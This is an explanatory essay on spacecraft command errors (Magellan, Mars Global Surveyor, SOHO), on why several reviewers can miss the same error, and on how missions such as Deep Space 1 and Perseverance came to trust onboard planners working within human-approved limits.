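JPL's *Magellan command error cause lost of four mapping orbits* describes how staff sent the Venus orbiter Magellan a routine update for pointing its radar but transmitted the files too close together. The spacecraft went into safe mode, in which it stops normal work and waits for instructions from the ground. A reviewer who checked only the contents of the files would presumably have found nothing wrong.

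An early JPL study, *Analyzing human errors in flight mission operations*, covers 1,580 incident reports from the Voyager and Magellan missions between 1977 and 1991. It classifies 38% of the errors as human. This figure can't be converted into an error rate because it is a share of reported problems, not of the commands staff sent.

In a later study, *The Art & Science of Managing Command File Errors*, Meshkat examined what makes errors more likely by comparing the number of errors in each month of a mission with several measures of what the team was doing. A correlation of 1 would mean that errors and a given measure always rose and fell together, and 0 would mean they had no linear relationship.

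| Monthly measure | Correlation with command file errors |
|---|---|
| Files sent | 0.57 |
| Novelty of the operations | 0.53 |
| Individual commands | 0.31 |
| Blocks of commands | 0.30 |
| Products made by the flight team | 0.22 |

The last measure is the closest to general workload, and its link with errors is weak. The link with files sent is stronger, but if every file has the same chance of an error, a team that sends twice as many files will make twice as many errors on average, so this link doesn't show that busy staff are more careless. Novelty is hard to separate from the number of files, since teams tended to send more files in months of unfamiliar work. Together, novelty and the number of files accounted for about 40% of the variation in errors.

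Meshkat's team built a spreadsheet that treats each file as a trial with a fixed chance of failure, and raises that chance by half in months of high novelty. Suppose a project sends 50 files a month and each has a 1% chance of an error. The expected rate is then one error every two months, or three every four months during novel operations. At the lower rate, the project would still have a 22% chance of going three months without an error. Meshkat warned one project that its recent run without errors might partly reflect how few commands it was sending and how repetitive they were.

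In a separate model of causes, the estimated chance of a command error in one project is 1.84% during early phases and critical events and 0.78% during the cruise to the destination. These appear to be chances per file, and Meshkat gives no observed rate per file to compare them with. The slides don't name the missions. A chart for one of them runs from September 2007 to December 2016, but the later years must be a forecast, because NASA's *Europa Clipper Uses New Software Assurance Process* (2015) already described the results. According to NASA, most errors had both technical causes, such as poor software or procedures, and human ones.

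NASA's *Lessons Learned* (2005) reports that problems on Mars Global Surveyor, Stardust, Mars Odyssey and Genesis led JPL to review its whole process for sending commands. JPL adopted nine recommendations, and the error rate fell on later missions. One of the two most important recommendations was to give every command a unique and clear identifier. But in June 2006, staff sent Mars Global Surveyor a faulty command that led to the loss of the spacecraft.

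### Mars Global Surveyor

NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007) reports that an internal board traced the loss of the orbiter, which had been working for ten years, to an attempt to correct a harmless discrepancy. The spacecraft had two redundant control systems that were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005, staff updated the direction the main antenna should point in an emergency, but they updated the two systems at different times and with slightly different numerical precision. Bryant's *Situational Awareness* (2015) describes what is clearly the same accident, without naming the spacecraft, and gives the difference between the two values as 0.00011 degrees.

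The team found the mismatch while reading out the spacecraft's memory and decided to correct it. In June 2006, the team sent the correction to the wrong memory address. This corrupted the antenna direction and disabled the limits that kept the solar arrays from turning too far. The spacecraft operated normally for another five months.

On 2 November, a command to move the arrays drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The onboard software treated the array as stuck and turned the spacecraft to an emergency orientation, which exposed one battery to the Sun. The battery overheated, and the software misclassified this as overcharging and stopped charging it. The other battery could not carry the full load, so both were probably empty within 12 hours. The antenna pointed away from Earth, so controllers could not see or correct the problem.

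The mission had several checks that might have prevented this. Its staff followed the existing procedures for changing settings, but the NASA board found those procedures inadequate to catch the errors. The team also tested the correction on the ground, but Bryant explains that the test confirmed only that the values reached the specified memory locations, not that the spacecraft would behave properly when it used them. If an engineer writes address 1201 instead of 1200, a test that looks for the data at 1201 will pass. To expose the mistake, the team would have had to look up the address independently or put the simulated spacecraft into its emergency mode.

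A proven command for the antenna setting already existed. But the team had found six other mismatches, most of which had no such command, and chose a general memory command for all seven. Bryant also notes that the antenna setting didn't need correcting, because the difference was negligible. A reviewer who checked only whether the correction was accurate would not have asked whether it was needed.

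After the faulty command was sent, periodic reviews of the stored settings might have found the damage, and the board concluded that the team should have carried them out. Controllers had one more opportunity during a 13-minute contact on 2 November. They saw many alarms and called in engineers, but the data indicated that the array was moving freely on its backup hardware and that the spacecraft was in no immediate danger. Two hours later, controllers could not pick up its signal. NASA had cut the mission's staff and budget over the years. The board found no direct evidence that the cuts caused the loss, but thought such cuts can increase risk.

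### SOHO and the procedure that kept its name

The Solar and Heliospheric Observatory (SOHO) is a joint ESA and NASA spacecraft launched in December 1995. A contractor's operations team ran it from NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, with support from ESA and the spacecraft's builder, Matra Marconi Space. The team lost contact with SOHO on 25 June 1998, and a joint NASA/ESA investigation board (1998) concluded that all the errors were made on the ground and nothing on the spacecraft had failed.

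SOHO had three gyroscopes to measure its roll. Gyro A controlled roll in safe mode and Gyro B detected excessive roll. Gyroscopes wear out, so the team modified three command procedures to run them less. An engineer from the builder told the team by e-mail that whenever it stopped Gyro A, it also had to enable a software function that would restart the gyro in safe mode. The usual shutdown procedure enabled this function.

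Until February 1997, a procedure called A_CONFIG_N only reconfigured the gyros after calibration. That month, the team added an option to stop Gyro A. The person who made the change did not know the system well enough and left out the restart function. The procedure kept its old name, and nobody outside the operations team heard about the new option.

The team did not use the option until 24 June 1998, when a scheduling problem with the ground antennas led it to calibrate the gyros and adjust the spacecraft's reaction wheels on the same day. The new script stopped Gyro A. A mistake in another procedure left Gyro B on a setting that made it report 20 times the true roll rate. The emergency then developed as follows, in local time at Goddard:

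- At 19:16, Gyro B's false reading triggered safe mode. Staff corrected its setting but did not notice that Gyro A had stopped.
- At 22:34, the control system, relying on Gyro A, fired thrusters to correct a roll that did not exist. SOHO began to spin, and within a minute Gyro B correctly triggered safe mode again.
- At 23:53, staff switched off Gyro B. It showed a roll while Gyro A showed none, so they had decided that Gyro B was faulty.
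- At 00:38, the growing roll had tilted SOHO too far from the Sun, which triggered safe mode a third time. Without a working roll gyro, safe mode could not stabilise the spacecraft.
- At 00:43, controllers lost contact.

The board concluded that checking whether Gyro A was spinning, at any time in those five hours, would have prevented the accident. ESA's *SOHO pointing at the Sun again* (1998) reports that the recovery team turned the spacecraft back towards the Sun on 16 September.

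| Check | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Change request for A_CONFIG_N | It stayed within the operations team, and nobody independent reviewed the change |
| Simulator test of the modified procedures | Nobody also went through the code line by line, and the simulator lacked some of SOHO's software updates |
| Review of the day's script | The script listed procedures by name, and the name A_CONFIG_N had not changed |
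| Simulation of the week's plan | NASA's simulator indicated problems, but the team began the plan while engineers were still analysing them |
| Instructions for leaving safe mode | Staff did not confirm that Gyro A was spinning or examine the data stored just before the emergency |
| Formal review before declaring a key component failed | Nobody convened it before staff switched off Gyro B |

The simulation might not have saved SOHO even if the team had waited, since the board does not say that the simulation had revealed the problem with Gyro A. The stored data would have helped more, because they would have made it obvious that the gyro was not spinning. The old control centre could not display them conveniently, a deficiency someone had reported in 1994. The new control centre could display them, and staff were working there when the first emergency began, but they moved back to the old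 one without bringing the data up.

### How one error gets past several people

The builder's engineer and the operations team's mission manager both supported switching off Gyro B. Their agreement added little protection because both assumed that Gyro A was working. A third person with the same assumption would probably have agreed too.

Reviewers with different knowledge can also miss an error when spotting it requires combining what they know. SOHO's operations team could read the language of the command procedures but did not know the spacecraft's design in detail, and the two resident experts from ESA and the builder, who did know the design, could not read the language. Even if all of them had signed off on A_CONFIG_N, nobody would have been well placed to see from the commands that safe mode had lost its gyro. Information was similarly divided between people before the Black Hawk shootdown.

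*Mission operations and command assurance* describes how JPL's command assurance staff moved from a spacecraft team to an independent team that reported directly to project management. An independent team can object without approval from the people whose schedule the objection would delay, but it still needs someone who understands the commands.

The two lost spacecraft also show that a change is hard to review when its effects come later. The error in Mars Global Surveyor's memory did no visible harm for five months, and the one in A_CONFIG_N did none for nearly 16. In both cases, someone reviewing ordinary maintenance would have had to ask what the spacecraft would do in a rare emergency mode. Even a change of date can have unexpected effects. NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1998) describes how Mars Global Surveyor repeated an engine burn by mistake in 1997. Staff had installed new ground software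 a day early without adequately reviewing the consequences, and the new software was incompatible with the software on board.

A record of success can make a change look safer than it is. SOHO's team had calibrated the gyros twice, in April and September 1997, since modifying its procedures, but neither calibration used the new option in A_CONFIG_N. According to *Command Errors*, mattdailis's undated notes on spacecraft operations, teams can validate a reusable command file thoroughly once and then check it less each time they send it. This saves work, but the approval should state the conditions under which the file is safe. The notes also describe false alarms on Curiosity. Software kept warning that command sequences were for the wrong version of the rover's flight software, and staff were used to dismissing the warning. After an upgrade changed the version, the warnings were correct.

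Time pressure made SOHO's situation worse. The plan for 24 to 29 June had no spare time, and the team had never attempted the gyro calibration and wheel adjustment so close together. The spacecraft's designers had meant safe mode to give staff at least 48 hours to understand a problem, but the team began its recovery about two hours after the first emergency and 46 minutes after the second. By then the builder's engineer was also dealing with the conflicting simulations and a scientist's request to service an instrument. The NASA/ESA board thought the team had gained false confidence from a hasty recovery in March 1998, which had triggered another safe mode but caused no lasting harm. Fatigue may also have contributed, since the decision to switch off Gyro B came just before midnight.

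### When two reviewers miss the same errors

Suppose a set of plans contains 1,000 errors, and each of two reviewers misses 10% of them. The first reviewer misses 100. The second misses 10 of those 100, or 1% of the total, only if the reviewers' misses are independent, meaning the second is just as likely to catch those 100 errors as any others.

If each reviewer misses 10% of errors, the share that both miss is 0.10 × *c*, where *c* is the chance that the second reviewer misses an error that the first missed. If the reviewers are independent, *c* is 10%. If both rely on the same wrong assumption, *c* can be close to 100%, and the second review then catches almost none of the errors that the first missed.

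Some cases fall in between, as when a planner and a validator share an incomplete model. Suppose all the reviewers have the same incorrect diagram of the spacecraft, so none of them can see 50 of the 1,000 errors. Each reviewer also independently misses 50 of the other 950, so each one's overall miss rate is still 10%.

| Errors missed out of 1,000 | One reviewer | Two reviewers | Three reviewers |
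|---|---|---|---|
| Independent misses | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 errors invisible to everyone | 100 | About 53 | About 50 |
| Identical misses | 100 | 100 | 100 |

With the incorrect diagram, a fourth or fifth reviewer would be almost useless, but correcting the diagram could expose all 50 remaining errors.

Reviewers who never talk to each other can still miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see. If each reviewer misses 2% of the easier half of the errors and 18% of the harder half, each misses 10% overall. Two reviewers working separately would then both miss about 1.6% of all the errors, rather than the 1% expected if every error were equally hard to see.

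Nobody has good figures for how much more likely one mission reviewer is to miss an error when another has missed it. In *Human Reliability in Spacecraft Development*, a study of errors in assembling spacecraft electronics, Ndu and Vaughn-Cooke compare dependent human errors to component failures that share a cause, and describe the available methods for estimating the dependence as largely subjective. Multiplying reviewers' miss rates together treats their misses as independent, so it probably understates the chance that they all miss the same error.

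### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

To estimate the value of review, a mission would need to know how many errors its reviewers caught as well as how many got through. Suppose it finds 17 errors in files it has already sent. If reviewers caught 20 others beforehand, they stopped about 54% of the known errors. If they caught 1,000, they stopped about 98%.

A useful record would list every error, where in the process it arose, which check found it and what it would have done to the spacecraft. It would also give the number of plans or files reviewed, the hours reviewers spent, and the correct commands they rejected or changed. It would have to include errors found after transmission, even months later.

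Some errors would get past the reviewers and never be recorded, but a mission could estimate how many by having two people review the same plans separately. Suppose one finds 40 errors, the other finds 35, and 28 are on both lists. The first reviewer found 80% of the second's errors, so if that rate holds for all errors, there are about 50. Together the reviewers found 47, so about three remain. If both reviewers tend to miss the same errors, however, the true number remaining will be higher. A mission could avoid this problem by planting known errors in a rehearsal, much as researchers gave airline pilots a route that the researchers knew was poor.

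No mission appears to have published a count of the errors that reviewers found before transmission. Meshkat used JPL databases of operational errors, their causes and their remedies, but the published analysis does not include such a count. For one project, Meshkat's model of causes gives average probabilities of about 24% for a mistake and 24% for a slip in carrying out a task, but only 1.65% for a command error. Part of the gap could represent errors that people or software caught in time, but Meshkat does not say so.

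## From approving each plan to trusting a planner onboard

An onboard planner can change a plan after transmission, so the people who approved the plan can't assume that the spacecraft will carry out the version they checked. NASA's Perseverance rover has used such a planner since October 2023. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026) reports that the rover revises its schedule an average of 16 times a day.

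### Delay, wasted time and brief events

Radio signals take roughly 4 to 24 minutes each way, R&D World reports, so getting approval for all 16 revisions would add 2 to 13 hours of signal delay a day. The rover would also have to be in contact with Earth each time. A veto would be no more practical, because the rover would usually be following the new schedule before anyone on Earth saw it.

On earlier rovers, engineers avoided this problem by writing a master sequence that fixed in advance when each activity started and when the rover woke, slept and heated its motors. They assumed long durations and low temperatures, so that a slow drive or a cold morning would not break the plan. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the Curiosity rover in which activities took 28% less time than planned on average. At that rate, a drive scheduled for an hour ends after about 43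 minutes, and a rover on a fixed schedule may stay awake but idle for the remaining 17.

Farther from Earth, a spacecraft that waits for instructions can miss an observation. Castano, Vaquero and colleagues (2021) point out in *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* that a lander in trouble can usually stop until people work out what to do, but a spacecraft flying past a moon can't. One of their examples is a plume erupting on Triton, a moon of Neptune. A signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, so the flyby could be over before anyone knew about the plume.

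### Approving windows and limits

Perseverance's staff send up a file of requested activities, each with a priority and the times when it may run. The planner builds the schedule from this file.

| | Fixed master sequence | Onboard planner |
|---|---|---|
| Content of each activity | People write and approve it | People write and approve it |
| Order and start times | People set them, with margin | The planner chooses them within approved windows |
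| Heating, waking and sleep | People set them | The planner calculates them |
| Constraints | People and software check them before transmission | The planner also enforces them during the sol |

The file can set a minimum battery charge, the charge that must be left for the next plan, and a limit on peak power. It can also make one activity depend on another. For example, a picture of the rover's new surroundings might require only that the drive has finished, whether or not it succeeded. If the file instead requires a successful drive and the drive fails, the rover skips the picture. A reviewer has to notice which condition the file contains, because both give the same schedule when the drive succeeds.

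Approving a window means accepting any start time in it. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) advise training users to expect that nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its window allows, even if a later start would save energy. If a picture is acceptable from 10:00 but best at noon, the rover will probably take it at 10:00.

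The planner has a function for preferred times, but the mission never switched it on. According to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025), some functions were not useful enough to justify the work of testing them and building tools for them. Scientists who want a picture taken at noon therefore have to narrow its time window, which leaves the planner less flexibility in scheduling.

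Hazelrig and colleagues think users already know what they want, and that the difficulty is getting them to state it up front. Chan and colleagues found in interviews that these preferences formed only gradually, and they expected onboard autonomy to make them even harder to draw out. The two groups may disagree partly because they have different kinds of decision in mind. A camera team probably knows which hours have good light, but people may not know which of two rocks deserves the last half-hour of the sol until geologists and engineers have discussed it.

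Staff on the ground make that second kind of decision. Perseverance's planner can reschedule a drive but can't replace it with drilling, because staff don't have time to prepare commands for several different versions of a sol.

### A drive that ends 40 minutes early

Suppose a rover has 75% of its battery charge at 11:00, and the ground has approved three activities. A drive along a set route may take up to two hours. A 30-minute panorama may start between 12:15 and 15:00, once the drive has finished. A 30-minute movie of dust devils is optional and must start by 13:30. Driving lowers the charge by 15 percentage points an hour, and camera work lowers it by 6. The charge must not fall below 40%, the floor Waldram gives for planning Perseverance's drives. All the other figures are invented.

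| | Forecast on the ground | What the rover does |
|---|---|---|
| Drive | 11:00–13:00 | 11:00–12:20 |
| Panorama | 13:00–13:30 | 12:20–12:50 |
| Dust devil movie | Does not fit | 12:50–13:20 |
| Charge at the end | 42% | 49% |

The ground team has to allow for the full two-hour drive, which would leave 45%. The panorama would bring this to 42% and the movie to 39%, so the movie does not fit in the forecast.

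On Mars, the rover reaches the end of its route at 12:20 with 55% left. The software's plan controller detects that the rover is idle and starts the panorama immediately, since the panorama's window is open and the drive has finished. The early finish also triggers the scheduler, which goes through the remaining activities in order of priority and finds that the movie now fits.

Nobody approved this exact schedule, but every part of it is within the approved limits. The rover could not have used the spare time to drive beyond its route. If it had arrived at 12:05, it would have had to wait ten minutes to start the panorama.

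Perseverance's planner uses the same simple method as Copilot, the ground scheduler, to limit the load on the rover's slow processor. Chien (2025), in an earlier talk also called *Trusted AI on Mars*, says that engineers proved the calculation always finishes. They also considered adjusting the time reserved for each rescheduling to match how long the calculation would probably take, but decided that the benefit did not justify the extra software and testing.

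### Remote Agent's 35 hours

NASA had given an onboard planner much broader control in 1999, in the Remote Agent experiment on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. Remote Agent took over four jobs that operators normally do, which *Mission Operations with an Autonomous Agent* (Pell, Sawyer and colleagues) lists as generating activities, sequencing them, analysing the spacecraft and recovering from failures. The operations team still set the high-level goals. *Dr. Marc Rayman's Mission Log* records that the team handed over control with a single command on the morning of 17 May.

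The designers had also planned for failures. JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command* gives the example of a camera that does not respond. The software would first switch it off and on again. If that didn't work, it would look for a new plan that still met the goals, and if the problem was too serious, it would wait for help from Earth.

Remote Agent ran the spacecraft for nearly a day and resolved a simulated instrument failure. Then, at 7:00 on 18 May, the team noticed that Remote Agent had not shut down the ion engine as expected. The component that issued commands had stopped, but other parts of the software were still running, according to SpaceDaily's *Bug In Deep Space Infects HAL* (1999).

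Engineers traced the fault to a timing error that occurred when two parts of the program exchanged information. Reviewing the plan probably would not have revealed the error, because it was in the software that carried out the plan.

JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* explains that the engineers knew the cause of the error and considered it safe to finish the tests without correcting it. They had Remote Agent make a new plan and fly the spacecraft for six more hours on 21 May. Energy Daily reports that the first run lasted 29 hours, which makes 35 in total. The experiment showed that a planner could run a real spacecraft, and the team learned how to diagnose it from the ground. But 35 hours with one serious software fault was little evidence that a planner could run a mission safely for years.

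### Planners in Earth orbit

Longer experience came from NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite. Its Autonomous Sciencecraft software searched new images for events such as volcanic eruptions, and a planner called CASPER rescheduled observations to follow up on them. The software was used for more than a decade, until the satellite retired in 2017. Parjan and Gaines describe how CASPER's developers tested it under typical, extreme and random conditions before relying on it. Earth orbit is also a relatively safe place to try an onboard planner, because staff can send new commands with very little delay.

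Despite this record, two Mars rover missions decided against onboard planning. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, engineers proposed in 2007 to put CASPER on the Mars Exploration Rovers together with AEGIS, a program that selects targets for a rover's instruments. The mission approved AEGIS but not CASPER. Curiosity's designers also evaluated an onboard scheduler and left it out. One likely reason is that a planner that controls heating and sleep could drain the battery or damage a motor, while a poor choice by AEGIS wastes one observation.

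JPL flight-tested another kind of onboard decision, called Dynamic Targeting, in 2025. The satellite takes an image of the area ahead along its orbit, analyses it and chooses where to point its main instrument, for example to avoid clouds. A satellite in low orbit covers about seven kilometres of ground per second, so looking 500 kilometres ahead gives it about 70 seconds to choose. That leaves no time for people to approve each target, though they can approve the rule for choosing targets. Chien lists Dynamic Targeting as part of a planned three-year demonstration with up to 50 satellites and other assets, some of which would also direct one another's observations.

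### Perseverance's gradual start

JPL began developing Perseverance's planner in 2016 and aimed to start using it 90 days after landing. The rover landed in February 2021, but the planner did not take over until 5 October 2023 because the mission first needed to get its ordinary operations working. The delay let engineers convert plans that had already run on Mars and test how the planner would have handled them.

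Parjan and Gaines report that the tests covered 154 requirements and revealed 57 anomalies. The team resolved each one by correcting the software or adopting a workaround, such as a new flight rule. Several critical anomalies involved heating, which is difficult because the time needed to warm a motor depends on the time of day and what the rover has just been doing.

The mission then gave the planner more control in stages.

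| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July and November 2022 | Staff rehearse planning with the rover's twin on Earth |
| May–July 2023 | The planner controls Perseverance in three tests, from about 30 minutes with dummy activities to a full sol with real ones |
| August 2023 | Staff carry out a full rehearsal with the twin |
| October 2023 | The planner takes over daily operations, but has to keep activities in their original order |
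| By May 2024 | The planner can also reorder activities and add optional ones |

More than 150 people took a training course before the October launch. For about the first six months, a planner specialist joined the staff who prepared the commands and those who studied the results. Waldram says trust came once operators were used to writing constraints, developers had confirmed that the ground tools encoded them correctly, and the mission was saving time and energy. The team then prioritized lifting the restriction on reordering.

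Staff still simulated the commands and checked them against the flight rules before sending them. This took a lot of manual work, at least at first. Shortly before landing, software could check only about 60 of the roughly 800 rules.

The mission also decided in advance what would make it return to fixed sequences. The criteria included planning shifts that remained too long, an accumulation of workarounds, and weaknesses in how commands were checked. The team was least tolerant of heating problems and expected to go back at the slightest sign of one. By March 2025, the mission had returned to fixed sequences only in special cases, such as software updates and the weeks when the Sun interfered with communications.

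The rover has separate fallbacks for smaller problems. If an activity can't start on time, the software delays it, and if the delay gets too long, the planner looks for another place for it in the schedule. The rover can also stop an activity that overruns or a drive that drains the battery too far.

### Measured gains and remaining problems

By December 2025, the planner had operated for more than 700 sols, during which Perseverance drove over 20 kilometres and collected more than ten rock cores. These totals show that the planner can handle the mission's normal work, but not how much of that work the rover would have done without the planner.

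Optional activities are a better measure, because the planner adds them only if enough time and energy are left. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the number of activities. Some of these activities might also have fit into a fixed schedule, so the planner's contribution could be smaller.

Before deployment, *Autonomous robotics is driving Perseverance rover's progress on Mars* forecast that the planner could cut energy use by up to 20% and complete some science campaigns in 25% fewer days. In the first year, the rover's operators estimated that it saved about 10% of the generator's output, or over 20% of what remained after powering essential systems. Whether this met the energy forecast depends on which total the forecast's 20% referred to.

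About half of the saved energy went unused. Waldram attributes this kind of waste to cautious forecasts by ground staff, who schedule too little activity. The battery then fills up, and the rover has to get rid of the excess energy. The prediction of 25% fewer days is harder to test, since nobody can know exactly what the rover would have done with fixed sequences.

Flexible heating has had mixed effects. Chien says it can improve measurements from SHERLOC, a spectrometer that works best at certain temperatures, because the instrument can start as soon as it is ready. Waldram lists SHERLOC among the hardware that tolerates flexible heating poorly, because its safe temperature range is narrow. The mission therefore has to limit the planner's freedom for some instruments even where flexibility helps.

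Of the 159 anomaly reports the mission filed between October 2023 and March 2025, 25 concerned the planner or the tools and procedures introduced with it. Six of these involved activities that failed. Waldram attributes more of the six to faulty heating data than to the planner's software. People had to review the heating data by hand, and they sometimes made mistakes.

Staff found far more of the 25 problems on the ground than on Mars. This is some evidence that checking before transmission still worked, although Waldram does not separate problems people noticed from those the simulator found.

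### Previewing thousands of executions

Software can simulate a large sample of the ways a plan might unfold, though there are far too many to simulate them all. In Castano and colleagues' method, staff first give ranges for what is uncertain, such as how long an activity takes or how likely a camera is to reset. The program picks random values from these ranges, runs the onboard planner in a simulated spacecraft and records what happens. After thousands of runs, staff can see how often each goal succeeded and compare groups of similar outcomes.

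Suppose the drive in the earlier example is equally likely to last any time from 70 to 120 minutes. If it lasts *D* minutes, it lowers the charge by *D*/4 percentage points, and the panorama and movie together lower it by 6. The movie fits if

75 − *D*/4 − 6 ≥ 40

which means the drive can last at most 116 minutes. The chance of this is 46/50, or 92%. The ground forecast left out the movie because it considered only the longest drive, while a preview would show reviewers that the movie will probably run.

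Sampling is less reliable for rare outcomes. With 10,000 runs, the estimate of 92% would typically be within about 0.3 percentage points of the true value. But a dangerous combination that occurs in one in 10,000 executions would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample. More runs would reduce that chance, but they wouldn't reveal dangers missing from the simulation.

Perseverance's engineers originally wanted to "simulate the multiverse" before sending each plan, but they now simulate the most likely case and respond to problems that actually arise. Hazelrig and colleagues argue that this is generally enough because the mission's own restrictions rule out most of the alternatives. For example, the rover uses most of its cameras only in daylight, and it can't use the instruments on its mast while the arm is placing an instrument on a rock. This approach is reasonable for a rover that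 can usually stop safely after a surprise, but it would be riskier for a spacecraft with only one chance to observe Triton.

Castano and colleagues tested mock-ups of their preview tools with six people, two of them from their own team. Over three days, the participants planned an imaginary flyby of Triton and then studied what the spacecraft had done. The researchers had added a camera reset, which caused the spacecraft to miss a high-priority target. The participants generally completed their tasks.

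The previews also affected how the scientists negotiated. In one case, adding an observation reduced the chance of getting another from almost 100% to 70%, and the scientist who wanted the second one felt it was compromised. The group then discussed how to avoid using the autonomous option. In another case, they debated which of three observations to give up, and then a detailed preview showed a 2% chance of getting all three. One scientist said that finding this out after a month of arguments would have caused a lot of "drama for nothing".

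An engineer in the study said that teams used to argue about which activities to leave out, but now had to rank them without knowing where the cutoff would fall. The study is useful for finding problems like these early, but it can't show whether previews help people reject bad plans because it had only six participants and no group working without the tools.

### Operators' objections

Experienced operators often found Perseverance's planner hard to predict. They expected it to make sensible choices about heating and were surprised by how "dumb" it could be, as Hazelrig and colleagues put it. Some of its heating calculations also relied on workarounds that users could not see, so the rover sometimes seemed to violate the laws of physics.

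The designers responded partly with training and partly by changing the ground tools. For example, an activity with a narrow window could miss it if a motor took longer than expected to warm up. Whenever a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the tools now add a dummy activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so the rover wakes and begins heating sooner. This uses extra energy, but operators don't have to work out the planner's behaviour in each case.

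Failures can also be harder to diagnose. When a fixed sequence fails, staff can often look for a wrong command. With the planner, an activity may fail even if every command is correct, because an earlier activity ran long and pushed it out of its window. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that new kinds of failure can shake operators' confidence, and that people tolerate the resulting sense of helplessness only because the benefits are so large.

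Castano and colleagues suggest comparing spacecraft data with the groups of outcomes in the preview. If the data match a group in which a camera reset delayed the observations, staff have a likely explanation to check. If they match no group, the fault may be in the spacecraft or in the model.

Operators also worry about losing track of the vehicle's condition. To plan the next sol, they need to know how much charge the rover has and which activities it completed, and the planner's changes make both harder to predict. On Perseverance, the planner specialists compiled a record of which activities had run, and other engineers later took over their duties. The minimum charge for the next plan also limits how much lower than expected the charge can be.

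A distant spacecraft may not be able to send enough data for such a record. Castano and colleagues propose estimating the missing information from the data that do arrive, using models of the spacecraft and its surroundings. For example, if the spacecraft reports no plumes on Triton, there may be none, or the detector's threshold may be too high. The software could estimate which is more likely from how often scientists expect plumes and how often the detector misses them. The result would depend on those assumptions, and the images needed to check it may be too large to send.
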